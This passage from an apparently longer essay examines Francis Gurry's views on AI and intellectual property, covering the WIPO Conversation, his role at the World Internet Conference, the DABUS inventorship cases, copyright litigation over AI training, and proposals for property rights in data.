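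Governments and other participants met on 27 September 2019 for the first session of the WIPO Conversation, to work out which questions they should be asking. WIPO published a draft issues paper in December, invited comments from anyone, and received more than 250 submissions. A revised paper followed in May 2020. The second session, from 7 to 9 July, was online, with two hours of discussion a day so that people in as many time zones as possible could join.

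The revised paper consisted mostly of questions. Some concerned ownership, such as whether the law should recognise a machine as an inventor, whether training AI on copyright works without permission infringes copyright, and whether data need new kinds of rights. Others were more practical, such as how an inventor can adequately describe an algorithm that keeps changing as it learns, and whether people should be paid when someone uses their likeness in a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording. There were also questions about how countries with little AI expertise could keep up, and who should answer for decisions that IP offices make with AI tools. WIPO had a direct interest in that last question because it was distributing such tools itself.

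The process under Gurry produced an agenda but no agreement on rules, as he had promised. Governments might not have taken part on other terms. The agenda was still useful because it raised the issue of AI training on copyright works with governments more than two years before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to the public.

Daren Tang, Gurry's successor, continued the Conversation and widened it to other new technologies. WIPO then held its first Global Forum on IP and AI, covering all types of IP right, in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026 (WIPO, *Global Forum on IP and AI*, 2026). 王 (2026), in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Tang's opening speech asked what the IP system should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how it could adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public could agree on workable licences and payment.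 Participants broadly agreed that AI challenged the ideas of author and inventor. WIPO plans to hold the forum every year so that countries can exchange experience.

Much of this was already in the 2020 paper, though there is now more interest in practical measures such as watermarks and licensing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *WIPO's AIII Meeting*, a post on a personal blog, described another WIPO project, the AI Infrastructure Interchange. Its participants don't set legal rules but work on ways to record who owns a work, what uses the owner permits and who should be paid. If that description is right, WIPO is still following Gurry's approach.

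### Platforms, treaties and national rules

Gurry thought countries had to cooperate on AI because the technology and its data cross borders. At a minimum, their IP systems had to work together. He thought shared rules could also keep competition fair, and that cooperation could stop the gap between countries with and without the technology from growing. But he believed governments were putting less effort into making rules together than at any time in 70 years.

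In July 2020, Gurry told INTA that his alternative was "platforms, not treaties". A platform in this sense is a shared service or database, such as WIPO Translate, that institutions can use without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty. Gurry still considered treaties important, but said they were rare and hard to get. As an example of governments making rules for themselves, he cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which the EU had not brought to any international body. "But if data are not international, what is?" he asked. He compared the post-war system of international institutions to a Model T Ford holding up traffic on a motorway.

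In his last speech to WIPO's assemblies that September, according to WIPO, he said that technology was connecting people but colliding with protectionist policies that were separating them. He expected technology to prevail in the long run, but thought only global cooperation could make that happen peacefully.

The GDPR can also serve as an argument for acting alone. The EU took about four years to turn a proposal into a binding law with heavy fines, and many foreign companies have to comply with it when they handle the data of people in Europe. WIPO's members took more than twenty years to agree on their 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge. National laws also let governments try different approaches before settling on one, which is useful when a technology changes quickly. But companies then have to deal with conflicting laws, and small countries may have to follow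 rules they had no part in writing.

Supporters of binding treaties object that nobody has to join a platform. Gurry's own record supports this objection, because the Accessible Books Consortium relies on the Marrakesh Treaty for its exchanges between countries. A platform is enough for sharing translation software, but making an AI company pay an author who objects to the use of a book requires a legal duty. Gurry seems to have understood this limit, since he told the London conference that the policy questions would ultimately need an international answer.

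In 2017 he also said that the issues raised by new technologies might require a new institution, or only better cooperation between existing organisations. He added that governments should create a new organisation only where there was an unfulfilled need.

### Vice-chair of the World Internet Conference

After leaving WIPO, Gurry became vice-chair of the World Internet Conference (WIC). It grew out of a summit held in the Chinese town of Wuzhen since 2014, and in July 2022 it became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Its founders were the mobile industry association GSMA, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, a Chinese research laboratory and two Chinese state internet bodies. Most reports of Gurry's work there come from the WIC or Chinese state media, which tend to give only a sentence or two of what he said and have an interest in choosing remarks that favour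 China.

On 9 July 2025 he opened a WIC workshop on responsible AI in Geneva, during a summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies (China Daily, 2025). The speakers included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who chairs the WIC's AI committee; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who helps lead its safety program; and a Beijing internet regulator. The workshop recommended that laws, ethical guidelines and technical standards keep up with the technology. It also called for better protection against bias and loss of privacy, and for more help for emerging economies. These aims are sensible but very general, and China Daily reported no commitments by governments or companies to carry them out.

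Gurry was more political at the Wuzhen summit that November, where he praised China's "enduring commitment to multilateralism and global cooperation" in science and technology, according to Xinhua (2025). The agency also paraphrased him as calling China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a timely and effective step. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that, at its Asia-Pacific summit in April 2026, he warned that AI's rapid progress could leave many people and countries behind and said people needed the skills to take part. He had expressed the same concern about unequal access to technology while at WIPO.

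On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding treaty of the organisation he endorsed, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, the founders included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States or any EU member. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

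It is debatable whether WAICO meets Gurry's own condition for a new organisation. Its supporters say it gives poorer countries a larger role. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Thailand's prime minister welcomed its creation and said emerging economies must help shape AI, not merely consume technology developed elsewhere. But the UN was already running a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva nine days before the signing and included civil society groups such as the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026).

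WAICO is also part of the rivalry between China and the United States. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should not be a solo performance by one country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, read the speech as an appeal to the developing world and a criticism of American policy. WAICO could still help with training and technology sharing, but it will struggle to set global rules if the United States and the EU stay out.

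Gurry's involvement in the WIC has a reasonable justification. China is one of the world's leading AI powers, so global rules would achieve little without it, and the WIC gives Western researchers regular contact with Chinese experts and officials. But the WIC's summit also helps the Chinese government promote its ideas about the internet. Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders criticised the summit for this in 2015, with Amnesty urging technology companies to reject China's approach to internet control and Reporters Without Borders calling for a boycott.

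The government still uses the summit this way. In November 2026 it drew about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). China blocks many foreign websites and news services, but *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Premier Li Qiang told the delegates China opposed a "digital iron curtain".

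A former head of a UN agency gives credibility to an event like the one at Wuzhen, whatever his reasons for attending. In 2020 Gurry had argued that WIPO and other nineteenth-century organisations survived two world wars because they did technical work, and that this work should stay technical. His praise for China's diplomacy at Wuzhen went well beyond technical matters. He may also have raised censorship or other disagreements with his hosts, but Chinese state media would probably not have reported it.

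## Gurry's views on AI and ownership

Gurry gave his views on AI and ownership in interviews and short speeches, mostly while he was head of WIPO. He often ended with a question, which suited his role because WIPO's member states make the rules, but he also took positions.

### Machines as owners and inventors

In *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, a 2018 WIPO Magazine interview that WIPO reposted in January 2019, Gurry said that "from a purely economic perspective" there was no reason not to use IP to reward inventions and works made by AI. He set aside two other aims of the IP system, just reward for creators and protection of their moral rights, and added that the answers were not yet clear.

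Gurry sounded firmer in June 2019, when he said in Managing IP's *Preview* that there should "always be a human at the end of it" because liability and property rights are connected. In October, he said in WIPO's *Intellectual property in a data-driven world* (2019) that society should first decide what outcome it wanted. He said giving rights to machines might win support if people thought it would encourage innovation, but he asked how it would work, since a human has to benefit from the right at some point.

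The three statements are compatible if protecting an AI's output is treated as a separate question from whether the machine can own it. Suppose a drug company's AI designs a new molecule without human help. The law could refuse a patent, give one to the company or give one to the machine. In 2018 Gurry saw an economic case for some kind of protection but did not say who should hold it. In 2019 he objected to the machine holding it. A patent for the company is consistent with everything he said. The statements still differ in certainty, since "always" rules out an experiment that he seemed willing to consider four months later.

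His economic claim was too strong, though. Patents raise prices, so they are worth having only if they produce inventions that people would not otherwise get. If AI makes inventing much cheaper, companies may need less protection, or none in some fields.

Gurry's argument about liability rested on the example of a driverless vehicle or drone that crashes into a primary school. If an AI system had written the vehicle's software and legally owned the rights in it, and if liability followed ownership, the injured children's families would have to sue the AI system, which has no money or insurance. The developer and the vehicle's operator could each reply that they did not own the software. Gurry wanted to avoid that result.

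But liability for accidents does not normally depend on who owns the IP. A university that licenses a braking patent to a carmaker is not usually responsible if the carmaker fits the brakes badly, and the carmaker can't escape a claim because the university owns the patent. Courts ask who made the product, who operated it and whether anyone was careless. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Gurry told Managing IP that responsibility probably lay with the person who created the AI and put it into operation, which bases responsibility on conduct. His example is a good reason not to make a machine solely responsible for an accident, but it is little help in deciding who should hold a patent.

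The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. He listed himself as the applicant (WIPO, 2019), so he was not asking for a machine to own anything, and Gurry's objection does not apply to his case.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who runs the project behind the applications, supplied the main arguments. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported his view that recognising computers as inventors would encourage people to build creative machines. In comments sent to the US patent office, Abbott made a similar case for copyright, arguing that without protection a business might avoid AI even where it did better work than a person. He also made an argument from honesty, that taking credit for a machine's work does the machine no harm but diminishes people who created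 something without such help. The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality* calls his general principle "AI legal neutrality", meaning that the law should look at behaviour regardless of whether a human or a machine is behind it.

Speakers at the first WIPO Conversation also worried that companies that can't patent what their AI invents may keep it secret, so the public would lose the disclosure that patents are supposed to provide. This seems a better argument than the one about incentives, because a company that cares mainly about money can usually find an employee who contributed enough to count as the inventor.

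Thaler has lost almost everywhere. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether applications deserve one. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor the same year, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2022) and the UK Supreme Court (2023) both held that an inventor must be human. They were interpreting existing statutes, so legislators can change the rule. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, September 2026) reported that the United States, the EU and India still required human inventors, although updated guidelines let people claim patents on inventions they made with AI's help.

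In *Human to machine innovation*, Igbokwe (2024) proposed treating the AI's programmer or owner as the inventor. Without this, Igbokwe argued, unowned AI inventions would join the prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge new applications, and make many later inventions look obvious. The proposal would provide the human at the end that Gurry wanted, but it stretches the word "inventor" to cover people who may only have bought the AI.

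Thaler also sought copyright protection. A US appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. People can still protect their own contributions. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office accepted the author's text and arrangement but not the AI-generated pictures.

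Other countries go further by protecting the output and making a person its owner. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the person who had chosen the prompts and settings. Since 1988, British law has given copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, though the government consulted in 2024 on ending this.

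All these rules depend on being able to tell what a machine made. In Washington in February 2020, Gurry called this the biggest challenge apart from policy itself, and WIPO quoted him as saying, "I don't have any answer to this." The American rule makes the problem worse because applicants who admit to using AI may lose protection they could have kept by concealing it.

### Training on copyrighted works

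Gurry thought machine ownership was getting too much attention. In the October 2019 interview he said that "far more important questions" concerned the use of data, and asked whether feeding copyrighted material into an AI system for learning was an infringement. He left this open for two reasons. Nobody knew what effect a restriction would have, and it might never be clear whether a system had used copyrighted material to produce a particular work. He had raised the matter of payment in 2018, with the example of a music system that learns from Mozart, Beethoven or a contemporary composer. At what stage, he asked, should the human origin of the data count for something? (Only the contemporary composer would have a copyright to enforce.)

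His doubt about detection has proved partly wrong. Tracing a new song to a particular old one is still hard, which matters for any scheme that pays royalties by use. But evidence of copying often comes from the developer's own files. A lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, established that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Some models also reproduce long passages from their training data. As Mills notes, the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on.

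Rights holders do not all oppose the technology. In a statement to WIPO, CISAC (2024), a confederation of authors' societies that represents more than five million creators, called generative AI both a "double-edged sword" and a powerful ally. Authors' societies generally want developers to ask permission, pay and disclose what they use. Their best argument is about competition, because a developer can copy a photographer's whole portfolio for commercial gain and build a system that sells pictures to the photographer's former clients.

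Developers reply that a model, like a human reader, learns facts, styles and patterns, which copyright has never protected. OpenAI also told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This argument is weaker than the comparison with a reader, because needing something is not usually a reason to have it free, although asking millions of owners individually would be impractical. The problem with the comparison is that a model can write thousands of books a day, which no human reader can do.

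American courts decide such cases under fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied this test two days apart in June 2025 and disagreed about the market effect.

William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different. He compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he did not excuse the company for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

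Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors who sued it had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought a flood of AI-written books could damage the market for books written by people, and that training without permission would often be illegal for that reason. By that reasoning, authors with better evidence could win.

The first major appeal ruling went against an AI company, ROSS Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a rival search tool on them. The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The decision is a clear warning to companies that train a product on a competitor's material in order to replace it. It does not settle whether training chatbots is fair use, and it binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit's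 region, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

The most closely watched case combines suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. It was still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). McDermott (2026) reported in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that the Second Circuit revived a separate suit by two publishers against OpenAI on 4 December. The lower court had found that the publishers lacked standing, the kind of concrete injury a claimant needs to sue. The Second Circuit therefore did not rule on whether training is lawful.

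European courts have split as well. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could repeat them. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that an image model made by Stability AI was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs. The claimant, Getty Images, had dropped its complaint about the training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain.

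Gurry returned to the subject in Geneva in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Strengthen Digital Governance and International Cooperation to Build an Inclusive Digital Future* (2025) reports that he described "quite a bitter division" between technology and culture, with 46 lawsuits in the United States alone. He said the British government had sided with technology companies, despite the country's strong cultural industries, because it did not want to put its own firms at a disadvantage. The government had proposed allowing training unless owners opted out, but had not made this law. Gurry considered the fear of putting domestic firms at a disadvantage a classic reason for international action. The Getty case supports this view, since a country with strict rules may only drive the training abroad. He still did not say whether he thought training was infringement.

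### Data as property

AI systems learn much from sensor readings, customer records and laboratory results, which often fall outside both copyright and patents. Gurry changed his emphasis on whether the law should make such data property. In October 2017 he told WIPO Magazine that some redefinition of property rights in it "appears inevitable". Two years later he did not foresee a new right that people could register, but he still thought a right might emerge by another route.

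In London in June 2019, Gurry described the underlying problem as "how you balance openness and closure". AI improves when developers can get more data, but a company might not collect data if competitors can take it. He thought governments could open up their own data and the results of research they pay for, but could not reasonably make companies share confidential data with competitors.

Companies already protect much of their data as trade secrets. Gurry called these "relational rights" because they depend on how one party got the information from another. A subcontractor that gets a weather company's readings to make maps can't use them to launch a forecasting service, but a rival can record the same temperatures with its own sensors. The reasoning is close to that of breach of confidence, the subject of Gurry's doctorate, although he did not draw the connection in the interview. He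 asked, but did not answer, whether relational rights were enough for an economy that depends on data.

Gurry drew his other route to property from the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law of about 1754 BC. As he described it, the code gave nobody a property right in sheep but punished anyone who stole a neighbour's. A ban on taking data can similarly work like a property right. Suppose a law forbids anyone to collect the weather company's readings without its consent. The company would then have most of an owner's powers, even though the law never mentions property. It could charge a farmers' cooperative for consent, refuse a rival, or sell its control along with the business.

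The example explains how such a right could arise but is less helpful in deciding whether it should. A law against stealing a neighbour's sheep already assumes that the neighbour owns them. Copying also differs from stealing sheep because the weather company still has all its readings afterwards. A ban on copying therefore needs its own justification, such as privacy or the cost of gathering the data.

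Advocates of open data doubt the second justification. In 2018, Gurry acknowledged their view that data are a foundation of AI and should be freely available. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns for access to knowledge, made the case to the WIPO Conversation in July 2020. KEI (2020) said that proposals for new rights often rely on the need to protect investment and "do not always end well". It cited the EU's rules on data as an unnecessary regime that had harmed innovators, and noted that the United States has no special right for databases.

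Good evidence supports part of this. The EU created a database right in 1996 to encourage investment. In 2005 the European Commission evaluated the right and could not show that it had increased database production. That is a poor result for a new form of property, though it does not prove that the right did harm.

Lawmakers have since moved mostly towards rules on access to data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products such as cars and farm machines obtain the data those products generate and share it with another company. It includes safeguards for trade secrets and bars the recipient from using the data to build a competing product, which partly addresses Gurry's concern about competitors. China has come closer to the registrable right that he did not expect. Since 2022, several of its regions have issued certificates for registered data,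 which holders can use as evidence in a dispute but which do not give them full ownership.

### Property beside privacy and security

In February 2020, Gurry warned a Washington conference held by WIPO and the US Copyright Office that property questions might "get drowned out" by the urgency of privacy, security and data integrity. He asked people who cared about copyright to assert the importance of property, which had long helped to organise markets. The message was welcome to that audience, and his schedule for the visit included the record and film industries' associations.

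Gurry was right that neglecting property would do harm. Developers trained their models while the law was unclear, and courts are now deciding what they owe for copying that nobody can undo. But legislators who are short of time have good reason to deal first with harm that money can't repair, such as the leak of medical records, because a court can still compensate an author years later. Gurry asked only that property stay on the agenda. His argument justifies that, but it would not justify giving property equal priority in every case.

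The subjects also overlap more than his warning suggested. In 2019 he listed privacy, security, competition and taxation alongside property as matters that could affect the use of data, and noted that some companies were already using privacy to attract customers. By the reasoning in the sheep example, a strict privacy rule can give a company valuable control over data that its rivals can't obtain.

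At a 2025 meeting of the World Internet Conference, Gurry said that policymakers had to decide how far to favour machine creation over human creation, and that they had not yet found the right balance. In his Geneva speech that July, he said that governments should encourage useful technology without ignoring traditional values such as culture. He did not say what either side should give up. His successor, Daren Tang, has been more definite about priorities. In People's Daily Online's *Human creators must remain at center of copyright system* (2026), Tang said that technology should support human creators and not replace them.

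Copyright law can only partly protect human creators. A composer can lose work to machine-made music whether or not it is under copyright, because a café owner who wants cheap background music may be happy to play tracks that nobody owns. Rules on training and payment probably matter more to human creators than rules on who owns the output, which supports Gurry's 2019 view of which questions were important.

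Gurry does not appear to have spoken publicly about people losing control of AI, or about AI causing a catastrophe. In April 2026 he attended a forum on AI security in Hong Kong, where the topics included reducing technological risk, and in July he opened a workshop on open-source AI in Geneva, but the World Internet Conference (2026) reported no remarks by him at either event. The dangers he has named are mostly economic and social: countries and workers left behind, laws that arrive too late, and harm to human culture. He came closest to discussing AI that physically endangers people when he used the crash at the primary school to ask who should pay.
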